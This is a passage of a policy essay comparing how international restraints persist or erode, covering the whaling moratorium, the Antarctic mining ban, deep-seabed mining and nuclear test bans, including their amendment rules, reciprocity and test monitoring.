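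The Commission accepted the draft specification in 1992 but hesitated to adopt the procedure. Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest in 1993. The Commission endorsed the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

By then members had added another condition. In its annual report for 1999, the International Whaling Commission said it would not consider catch limits other than zero until it had completed several further tasks, including a system of inspectors and observers. This demand was reasonable, because Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales after the Second World War that they never reported, and no formula can protect a stock from catches that nobody records. But governments argued for over a decade about who would pay for observers, how to trace whale meat, and whether agreeing to the scheme would oblige them to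 lift the moratorium. In 2007 the Commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse.

Few governments had much to gain from finishing the scheme. Those opposed to all whaling would have given up their best procedural argument for keeping catch limits at zero. The whaling states would have accepted closer supervision with no assurance of winning the three-quarters vote they still needed to set limits above zero. At Asilomar, the biologists adopted graded rules and agreed at the same meeting to resume work. Whaling has had equivalent rules since 1994, but they can't take effect without the consent of governments that don't want whaling to resume.

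One serious attempt at a bargain followed in 2010, when the Commission's leaders proposed an interim period in which the whaling states would accept lower catches under the Commission's control. In presenting the plan, the International Whaling Commission (2010) acknowledged that the hardest issues were the table of catch limits and international trade in whale products. Members failed to agree in Agadir that June, and Japan blamed the failure on the demand that it stop hunting in the Antarctic.

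Meanwhile, the reasons for keeping the limits at zero had multiplied. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda argued that the moratorium had always been temporary and that its promised review was still incomplete. Those who disagreed mainly cited marine biodiversity, low demand for whale meat, the Commission's budget and other growing threats to whales, rather than disputing the stock estimates. The United Kingdom urged every country to stop whaling and use whales only in non-lethal ways, such as tourism. A pro-whaling organisation complained that some governments now considered whaling "wrong in principle".

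### Objections, permits and departure

The moratorium has never bound every country that wanted to hunt whales. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union opted out in 1982 by lodging objections. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds.

Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993, under catch limits it sets itself. Norwegian whalers killed 736 minkes in 2014, the most in any year since the hunt resumed, and 507 in 2023, when the government's limit was 1,000. Weak demand and a shrinking fleet now constrain the hunt more than any rule does.

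Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), the moratorium clause. Members accepted the reservation by a margin of one vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Its whalers took 148 fin whales in 2022 and 24 in 2023, when the government suspended the hunt for part of the season over animal welfare.

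After giving up its objection, Japan relied on a provision of the convention that lets a member issue permits to kill as many whales as it chooses for scientific research. The meat must be put to use. Japan's first Antarctic programme killed more than 6,700 minkes between 1987 and 2005. A larger one followed, with an annual target of about 850 minkes, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Over the same years Japan asked the International Whaling Commission for a small commercial quota for its coastal towns. In 1999, as in previous years, the Commission refused its request for 50 minkes.

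Australia took the second Antarctic programme to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to four that the permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. It accepted that the programme involved research, but found that Japan had not shown that the programme's aims justified the number of whales it planned to kill. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minkes, far fewer than planned, but Japan had not changed the aims to match. Japan stopped for one season, then started a redesigned programme that killed 333 minkes in each of four seasons.

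Three months after its defeat in Florianópolis, Japan announced that it would leave the Commission. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its whalers sailed the next day. They now hunt only in Japan's waters, because Japan gave up Antarctic whaling when it left. They killed 294 whales in 2023, and in 2024 they began hunting fin whales as well, from a stock that the Commission's scientists had last assessed in 1975.

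Estimates of how many whales have been killed since 1986 are rough. Jennifer D. (2026), in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*, puts the number at more than 45,000. That is large for a period of zero catch limits, but only about two thirds of what whalers killed in a single year of the 1960s.

Whether or not opt-outs weakened the moratorium, the three countries' histories suggest that they helped keep members in the Commission. Norway kept its objection and has stayed. Iceland had filed no objection, left, and rejoined once it could have a reservation. Japan withdrew its objection under pressure, lost in court over the permits it used instead, and then left. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that a state with a lawful way to keep hunting has less reason to quit or to fight the moratorium by any means.

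The Commission lost control of hunts conducted under the opt-outs. In its 2024 statement *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains that Norway and Iceland hunt at less conservative levels than the Commission accepts as sustainable. The opt-outs also made a compromise less urgent. Whalers who could already hunt had little reason to accept strict supervision in return for permission, and their opponents had little reason to let the Commission approve a hunt they could not stop.

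When Japan left, the Commission lost its most powerful critic of the moratorium and any authority over Japan's catch limits. But the Antarctic hunt, which had caused the most anger, ended, and the whaling side lost a vote. On balance, the legal ways around the ban seem to have preserved its text by letting the states that most wanted to hunt do so outside it. This was tolerable because there were only three such states and few people were buying the meat. If whaling had been profitable and thirty states had objected, the same provisions would have left very little of the moratorium.

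### Would members adopt the moratorium today?

The case that the moratorium has become too rigid is strongest for minke whales, which the Scientific Committee estimates number about half a million in the Antarctic. For more than thirty years, the Commission has had a cautious procedure for calculating catch limits, which would keep the limit for depleted stocks at zero even without the moratorium. The moratorium therefore adds protection mainly for stocks that could withstand some hunting. A former chair of the Commission has argued in a scientific journal that the Commission is no longer useful and should dissolve.

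Some other species have recovered strongly. About 50,000 humpbacks have been migrating each year to feeding grounds in Antarctica, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). *IWC70*, a statement by the pro-moratorium campaign group OceanCare, treats the recovery of some populations as proof that the moratorium worked, but the whaling side can cite the same recovery as proof that it is no longer needed.

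Defenders reply that recovery is patchy. Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of their original number, and fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales survive. But both species had legal protection long before 1982 and would keep it if paragraph 10(e) disappeared, so these examples carry less weight than they seem to. The lack of an inspection scheme is a better argument. Without one, members would have to trust whaling fleets to report their own catches, which is what allowed the Soviet deception to go on for so long. Ship strikes, fishing nets and a warming ocean also kill whales or reduce their food, so a catch that looks safe on past data may be too high.

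Whether the moratorium has ossified also depends on whether members would adopt it today, and a 2018 vote comes close to testing that. Members reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium by 40 votes to 27. To adopt it as a new rule, they would have needed 51 of those 67 votes, so they could neither have created the moratorium that day nor repealed it. For abundant minke stocks, this fits the definition of ossification fairly well.

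In Lima in September 2024, however, a resolution proposed by the European Union passed by 37 votes to 12, with eight abstentions. It declared that the moratorium was still necessary for whale populations to recover fully, and supported it as a precaution against the other threats. Putting a new moratorium into the Schedule would have required three quarters of the 49 votes cast for or against, or 36.75, so 37 votes would have been just enough.

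That margin is too small to support firm conclusions. EIA also reports 12 votes against but lists 13 countries, and with 13 opponents a new moratorium would have needed 38 votes. But Peru and Colombia abstained only because the text mentioned a law-of-the-sea treaty that they have not joined. Attendance also mattered, since only 57 of the 88 members had voting rights that day, Japan had left, and delegates from several developing countries had struggled to get visas. Governments may also endorse a rule in a resolution more readily than they would accept it as a new legal duty. The vote does suggest that the moratorium has more support now than it did in 2018, and that a few absences could change the result in either direction.

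In Lima, Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a rival resolution to lift the moratorium. Its draft resolution at Hobart in October 2026 was also withdrawn, and Alberts reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored it, formally withdrew it. The Hobart draft needed only a simple majority, so the higher threshold for changing the Schedule cannot explain its failure.

If it had passed, the catch limits would still have been zero. Repeal would have required a separate amendment, with three votes in favour for every vote against. If the 37 governments that backed the moratorium in Lima all voted to keep it, repeal would need 111 votes, but the Commission has only 89 members.

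## Stacked conditions for changing a ban: mining in Antarctica

The ban on mining in Antarctica is harder to lift than the whaling moratorium, which a three-quarters vote at a single meeting could end. Lifting the mining ban would take several decisions, and any one of 26 governments could block the change by refusing to ratify it. Yet the ban grew out of a voluntary restraint that governments meant to keep only until they had agreed on rules for mining.

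### A restraint that depended on a mining treaty

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and froze seven countries' claims to parts of it, but did not mention minerals. The treaty's consultative parties, the members with voting rights because they carry out research in Antarctica, decide by consensus. They numbered 26 in 1991 and 29 by 2016.

At their eighth meeting, in 1975, the governments present urged everyone to refrain from commercial exploration and exploitation while they sought an agreement, according to a record published by CCAMLR, the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica. They repeated the appeal in a 1977 recommendation, published in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1978), which asked mining companies and other states to hold off "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". The restraint had no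 end date or fixed review date and depended on continuing progress towards a mining treaty.

The parties decided in 1981 to negotiate that treaty and held twelve sessions between 1982 and 1988. In June 1988, in Wellington, they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which covered prospecting, exploration and development but not scientific research. Its negotiators assumed that some mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. In 1989, when the convention was not yet in force, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described Antarctica as the last major area of the world without a system for governing mineral activities.

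### Why the planned replacement failed

On 22 May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention. Michel Rocard, the French prime minister, joined him in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, both men considered mining incompatible with protecting a fragile environment that was also valuable for monitoring global change. Their refusal was enough to stop the convention, because it could not enter into force without all the states that claim territory in Antarctica, including Australia and France.

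The biologists at Asilomar accepted graded rules partly because they were impatient to get back to work. By contrast, no company was waiting to open a mine in Antarctica, so governments could discard six years of negotiation without closing anyone's business. The slow pace of the talks probably mattered too, because in the eleven years between the 1977 recommendation and the convention, more governments came to doubt that mining could be made safe. If the parties had finished in 1980, regulated mining might well be lawful in Antarctica today.

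Rejecting the convention also undermined the restraint, because governments had agreed to hold off while they made progress towards a mining regime. Progress was unlikely once Australia and France, both claimant states, had refused. The two states therefore needed a replacement for the restraint, and they proposed a complete prohibition. Governments that had preferred the convention now had to choose between a ban and no firm rule. This is probably why the restraint hardened instead of continuing unchanged.

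The new talks opened in Chile in November 1990. By the end of April 1991 negotiators in Madrid had drafted a protocol to the Antarctic Treaty that included a mining ban.

### The exit that the United States wanted

Governments planned to sign the protocol that June, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*, the other 25 voting members were ready, but the United States said it needed more time. The dispute was about how future governments could lift the ban. A British minister told Parliament on 26 June that the parties had failed to agree on the review article and that the United States wanted more time to consider the procedure for amending the ban (Hansard, 1991).

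The United States had proposed that any country could leave the protocol on two years' notice. In Australia, Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness* complained that the United States had forced the other countries to let any one nation leave after 50 years and start mining. Under the much stricter final text, a country can give two years' notice only if a conference has adopted an amendment to the mining ban and that amendment has failed to enter into force within three years.

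President Bush accepted this compromise on 3 July. In a statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he said it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations". The parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991. It could not enter into force until all 26 states that were then consultative parties had ratified it, which took until 14 January 1998.

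### Articles 7 and 25, step by step

Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) is a single sentence with no expiry date: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 24 rules out reservations, so no party can opt out of the ban as Norway and Iceland did from the whaling moratorium. If two parties cannot settle a dispute over whether one of them is breaking Article 7 within 12 months, either can take it to an international court or tribunal.

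Article 25 governs changes. Until January 2048 the consultative parties can amend the ban only by unanimous agreement. They can still use that route afterwards, but from then on there is also a second procedure:

1. Any consultative party may request a conference to review the protocol, and the others must hold one as soon as practicable. The ban stays in force in the meantime.
2. The conference may adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties to the protocol. This majority must include three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
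3. An amendment to the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and under what conditions. The regime must fully safeguard the interests of states that claim territory and of those that do not recognise the claims.
4. The amendment enters into force when three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

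The Australian Antarctic Program's summary describes the majority in step 2 as a majority of the consultative parties. But the protocol says "the Parties", which its preamble uses for every state that has joined the protocol, with or without voting rights.

Step 4 gives each of the original 26 states a veto over ratification. The three-quarters requirement adds nothing for now, because three quarters of the 29 consultative parties is 22, and all 26 original states must ratify anyway. It would matter only if there were more than 34 consultative parties. The three states that gained voting rights after 1991 can block an amendment that requires unanimity, but they have no veto over one that a review conference adopts.

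The requirement for a mining regime applies to both procedures. Under Article 25, the ban continues unless such a regime is in force, so governments that want to lift it would first have to negotiate something like the convention they abandoned in 1989. The lack of a mining treaty, which was the reason for a temporary restraint in the 1970s, now keeps the ban in place.

The withdrawal clause weakens the vetoes. A government that refuses to ratify an amendment can keep the ban in force for itself and the states that stay, but it cannot bind the others indefinitely. After three years, they may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. They would also be free of the new mining regime, because the amendment containing it would not be in force. A reluctant government might therefore ratify the amendment to avoid unregulated mining.

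For this reason, the vote at the conference is a more important barrier than ratification. Seven of the original 26 states can block an amendment, and unless an amendment is adopted, no state has a right to withdraw under Article 25. A state that wants to mine but has no allies could therefore get a conference in 2048, but not an amendment or a right to withdraw.

### A state that wants to mine in 2048

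Suppose one of the original 26 countries requests a conference on 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force. That country has prepared well, and within a year the conference adopts an amendment with a complete mining regime attached. Ratification then takes about six years and three months, as it did for the protocol itself. The table compares the resulting dates with the earliest dates the treaty text allows.

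| Route | What has to happen | Earliest date under the text | Date on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous amendment | All consultative parties agree and ratify; a mining regime enters into force | No fixed date, and possibly before 2048 | April 2055 |
| Review conference | The conference adopts an amendment; all of the original 26 ratify it | 2048 | April 2055 |
| Withdrawal | The conference adopts an amendment; three years pass without its entry into force; the state gives two years' notice | January 2053 | January 2054 |

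The January 2053 date is possible only if a conference meets and adopts its amendment almost on the day of the request. Even January 2054 is optimistic, because the 1988 convention took six years to negotiate. If talks on its successor began in January 2048 and took as long, the conference would adopt the amendment in 2054 and the first state could leave in 2059.

A state that left the protocol would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes territorial claims and allows unannounced inspections. It might also have to change its own law. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that a 1990 US statute makes it unlawful to engage in or finance Antarctic mineral activity. Congress would have to repeal that statute before an American company could begin.

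### The ban does not expire in 2048

The mining ban becomes open to review in 2048, but it does not expire then, despite the common claim that it does. It continues if no government requests a conference, or if a conference cannot agree on an amendment.

The mistaken idea that the ban expires dates from the protocol's signing. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) reported a ban "for the next 50 years", though it also quoted the meeting's chairman as saying that the prohibition would be "virtually impossible to reverse after that". The consultative parties were still correcting the error in 2016, when they passed a resolution supporting the ban at their meeting in Santiago. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016), the resolution notes that the protocol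 does not expire in 2048.

*The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, argues that drastic change is unlikely because the parties find it so hard to agree on anything. That is reasonable, but from 2048 one government can force the others to discuss the ban, and the conference can adopt an amendment without unanimity. *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, from the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, warns that the ban is not immune to pressure. Such pressure would be most effective through the withdrawal clause.

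### Does the ban last only because mining does not pay?

Nobody has tried to mine commercially in Antarctica, before or since the ban, so the legal conditions may have had little to do with the outcome. William Muntean, who wrote the CSIS analysis, considers the natural obstacles much more important than the legal ones. Ice sheets up to three miles thick cover more than 98% of the land. At sea, the ice is too thick for heavy icebreakers during much of the year, and icebergs could strike a drilling platform. A company would have to build its own port, airport and hospital. A geologist estimated in 2018 that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel for extraction to be feasible. The record price at that time was about $150, set in 2008.

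The economic explanation accounts for a good deal. It fits the fact that no one seriously tried to mine before 1991, even though restraint was only voluntary until then. The US Geological Survey reviewed Antarctic petroleum in 1974, 1983 and 1991. These reviews coincided with energy crises and the minerals negotiations, which also suggests that interest rises when oil is scarce.

Low expected profits probably made the ban easier to accept, while uncertainty about the distant future gave countries a reason to contest its amendment clause. If everyone had believed that mining would never be profitable, the United States would have had little reason to delay the signing in 1991 to secure an exit. Mining companies in Australia attacked the April draft, so they too seem to have thought that they were losing something.

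The economic and legal obstacles are also hard to separate. Muntean points out that the freeze on territorial claims leaves a company with no property right in a deposit it discovers, so it could not keep rivals away. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, which makes commercial secrets hard to protect. Investors would face those risks even if oil rose above $200 a barrel, and the ban further discourages them from developing equipment for Antarctic conditions.

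Russia has come closest to testing the ban. In February 2020 a Russian firm that conducts seismic surveys in the Southern Ocean announced that it had found potential hydrocarbon resources of more than 500 billion barrels, but no extraction has followed. British members of Parliament discussed the announcement in hearings in 2024, and the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee raised it in February 2026.

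Whether such surveys break Article 7 depends on their purpose. The same seismic data can help a geologist reconstruct how continents separated or help an oil company decide where to drill, and the protocol permits "scientific research" without defining it. The 1988 convention addressed the distinction by treating prospecting as a mineral activity separate from research. The protocol has a firmer prohibition but gives its parties less guidance on what the prohibition covers.

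Russia has nevertheless joined in reaffirming the ban. Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban* reported that all 29 consultative parties backed the 2016 resolution, pledging to "retain and continue to implement" the prohibition. They renewed their commitment in the non-binding Helsinki Declaration of 2023, which Muntean (2026) identifies as the most recent reaffirmation.

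In 2016 the parties endorsed the ban unanimously, so they would apparently have adopted it again under the original rule. By the test of ossification, then, the ban persists because governments still want it, whereas the whaling moratorium could not have been adopted again in 2018. The endorsement is weaker evidence than a new ratification would be, since a government gives up little by renewing its support for a ban on mining that it could not do at a profit.

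Support for the ban also does not extend to every kind of protection. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that CCAMLR's members failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on a new protected area. Many of the same governments sit on that commission, which also works by consensus. A failure to agree keeps the mining ban in place, but it leaves the sea open to fishing when the proposal is for a new marine reserve.

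### The deep seabed, where companies want to mine

The deep seabed shows what can happen to a much weaker restraint when companies do want to mine. Parts of it hold potato-sized nodules rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining by the convention's members beyond national waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but has not adopted rules for commercial extraction.

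The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, support a moratorium until scientists know more about the risks. The campaign group's title implies that a moratorium already exists, but the International Seabed Authority has never adopted one. Unfinished rules have held its members back from mining, and the members could finish those rules.

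In July 2026 the Authority's council again delayed the rules and extended a disputed exploration contract (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). This did not satisfy supporters of a formal halt. Michel (2026), who had called for a precautionary pause earlier in the year, wrote in *Kingston’s Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* that he had expected governments to choose caution over haste.

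The United States never joined the convention and has not waited for the Authority. It has its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, began applying under that law in 2025 for permission to mine in international waters. The US ocean agency, NOAA, later certified the exploration application, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued in September 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency had not released the documents the public needed to comment.

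In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13% on the morning of the announcement.

The US government is also opening the seabed in its own waters to mining, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. In August, it planned to auction leases near the Northern Mariana Islands (Tomesco 2026, *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*). By 20 November, it had awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea mining, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

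The restraint came under strain where companies saw a profit, which is consistent with the economic explanation, but the two cases also differ legally. The United States has ratified a ban on mining in Antarctica that allows no reservations and only a conditional exit, and a US statute also forbids mining there. It has accepted no such ban for the international seabed, where US law allows mining. The comparison suggests that commercial interest can overwhelm a pause that rests on unfinished rules, but it is poor evidence about whether the Madrid Protocol would hold if Antarctic oil became profitable.

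Lawyers are now looking for ways to constrain a country that stayed outside the seabed treaty. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, already obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes measures that governments already use against illegal fishing, such as port controls and trade restrictions. These could make unilateral mining less profitable even if no court could stop it.

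In October 2026, Greenland's parliament asked for a law that would ban deep-sea mining until the end of 2029, according to Arab News' *Greenland takes a step toward banning deep-sea mining* (2026).

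## Reciprocity, monitoring and substitutes: nuclear test bans

The Antarctic mining ban has never had to stop a government that was ready to mine, but limits on nuclear testing apply to governments that have weapons, test sites and often a reason to test. One such limit collapsed within two weeks in 1961. Yet none of the five original nuclear powers has announced a test since 1996, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force.

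### The halt of 1958 and its collapse

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1958 to negotiate an end to nuclear testing, according to a chronology in Time, and talks opened in Geneva that October. The three governments stopped testing during the talks, although no treaty required it and nobody inspected their test sites. President Eisenhower had offered to renew the American halt a year at a time if the talks made progress on an inspection system.

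The talks stalled on that point. In 1958 the United States made frequent on-site inspections a condition of any ban, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to a fear of spying, because inspectors might have found out how far Soviet leaders had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons.

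In February 1960 the United States proposed to begin with a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union refused. A month later the Soviet Union called for a voluntary halt to all major tests, but Western governments would not agree without better means of detection. A summit in Paris collapsed in May after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

By then the halt had lost its formal basis. Eisenhower had let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. After that, each participating government refrained from testing only because the others did. France, which had never joined the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

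*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how officials in Washington who wanted to test low-yield battlefield weapons pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to end the testing halt. Kennedy had campaigned for a test ban, and once in office he promised not to resume atmospheric tests and to exhaust diplomacy before testing underground. Even so, whether to resume testing dominated his administration's early discussions of arms control, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

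The Soviet Union resumed testing first, starting a long series on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. One test that October yielded about 50 megatons, equal to 50 million tonnes of TNT, and was the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after a personal appeal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, failed. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

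The size of the Soviet series suggests that preparations began during the talks. The halt had stopped explosions but not the design of new bombs, so both sides had a backlog of untested weapons. This backlog was a form of overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause and can produce a sudden jump when the pause ends.

The breakdown also made another informal halt harder to arrange. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state opposing a return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*, a list of that month's documents.

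### Why the 1963 treaty was a different restraint

The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 did not turn the 1958 halt into law. The halt had covered every kind of test, while the treaty prohibited tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The treaty also had no end date, and it followed almost two years of intense testing.

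The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty resembled the American proposal of February 1960 more than it resembled the testing moratorium of 1958–61. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside Soviet territory, so a ban on such tests needed no inspectors. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

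The breakdown helped to produce the treaty. Atomic Archive attributes the negotiations to public alarm about fallout, which the resumed tests had made worse. Burr and Montford also describe the treaty as a response to fallout, reached after years of failed work on a comprehensive ban. If the halt had lasted, governments would have had less fallout to worry about and perhaps less reason to settle for a partial ban.

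The partial ban held among the countries that joined it. More than a hundred other countries signed it, and the three original parties never resumed testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

But the treaty did little to slow weapons development. Hall notes that all the nuclear powers went on testing underground, where most of the world's nuclear tests took place, to develop new weapons. By removing the fallout, the treaty probably removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban, which took another 33 years to negotiate.

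The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk, the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments about Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

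### The treaty of 1996 and its 44 vetoes

The present halt began as separate national decisions. By the end of 1992, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had carried out their last tests. In 1993 the UN General Assembly asked negotiators in Geneva to draft a comprehensive ban, and talks began in January 1994.

The test ban talks gained a deadline in 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, says the states agreed on the basis of a commitment to finish the test ban by 1996. During the talks, France and China both announced that they needed some final tests, which they completed before signing.

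The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, and has no end date. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, so the list includes every country then thought capable of building a bomb. Thirty-five of them have ratified. The other nine fall into three groups:

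- **Signed but never ratified:** the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel.
- **Ratified, then revoked:** Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 but is still a signatory.
- **Never signed:** India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Any one of these nine can keep the treaty out of force, however many other countries join. Floyd (2026) counted 178 ratifications in February, and CTBTO's *Press Releases*, a list from the organisation that Floyd heads, records another in July by Tonga, which is not one of the nine. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999, when 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, with 67 votes needed.

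The Antarctic mining ban had a similar rule, but the states whose ratification it required had already agreed on the ban by consensus. The test-ban negotiators included India on their list of required ratifiers, although they knew it would not sign, because some governments did not want to be bound unless every potential rival was. A lower threshold would have brought the treaty into force years ago, but probably without several of the states whose tests mattered most.

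Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it enters into force. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stated that a nuclear test would do so, and the council recognised their statement in a resolution the same month. The duty gives the halt some legal force in the United States, Russia and China, but none in the three countries that never signed. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory can also easily end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify.

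### Ten announced tests in thirty years

Since the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, only the three states that refused to sign it have announced nuclear tests.

| Country | Dates | Announced tests |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11 and 13 May 1998 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 28 and 30 May 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, September 2017 | 6 |

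The number of nuclear tests since 1996 depends on how one counts explosions set off almost together at one site. India said it had exploded five devices and Pakistan six, but the usual convention treats such a group as a single test. Floyd (2026) put the total at fewer than a dozen in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, a speech to diplomats in Geneva. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 tests in the previous fifty years, or one every nine days. At that rate, they would have carried out about 1,200 more in the last thirty years.

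More than nine years have passed since North Korea's test in September 2017, the longest gap since testing began in 1945. This restraint is not all due to the treaty, since most of the governments that signed it had already decided to stop. But some of them have since had reasons to change their minds, and none has openly done so.

### Reciprocity

A halt to nuclear testing can last without a binding treaty if each government refrains as long as its rivals do. Halts by one side alone have been less successful. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

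The US Congress wrote reciprocity into law in 1992. It barred underground nuclear tests after September 1996, but only until a foreign state tested after that date. India's tests in 1998 met this condition, yet the United States did not resume testing. Pakistan, by contrast, tested 17 days after India did. Governments seem to respond to tests by a direct rival rather than to every breach of the norm.

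Russia's restraint is similarly conditional. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, President Putin said it was matching the American position and would test only if the United States did. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu warned in August 2026 that a resumption could trigger reciprocal tests, as Lederer reported. The expectation of retaliation discourages any of these governments from testing first. It also means a single American or Russian explosion could end the whole halt within months, as the Soviet tests did in 1961.

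A government that follows this policy needs to know whether its rivals are testing. In the late 1950s, governments had no reliable way to detect small underground explosions.

### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's organisation now runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive material. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. The network has detected all six North Korean tests, including the small one in 2006. It also helps clear countries of false accusations. In 2026 Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Floyd had rejected online claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

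The network can identify nuclear explosions with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield at Hiroshima. It detects much smaller events, but cannot always determine what caused them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate by two experts that comparing new signals with records of past explosions at a known test site may lower the threshold there to a few tonnes.

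A government can also muffle a test by exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Much less energy reaches the rock than in an ordinary underground test, where the bomb sits close to it, so distant sensors record a weaker signal. The US National Academy of Sciences reported in 2012 that the greatest recorded reduction in signal was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. It expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of about four tonnes in salt, or between 7.5 and 15 tonnes in harder rock.

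Tests small enough to escape detection matter because they can still be useful. Liang's summary of the academy's findings suggests what a government could gain from testing at each level.

| Type of experiment | What a government could learn | Likely detection |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself | Safety; checks on computer codes; some simple weapon designs | Below the network's general threshold |
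| Yield below 100 tonnes | Safety; development of low-yield fission weapons | Below the general threshold, though perhaps detectable at a well-studied site |
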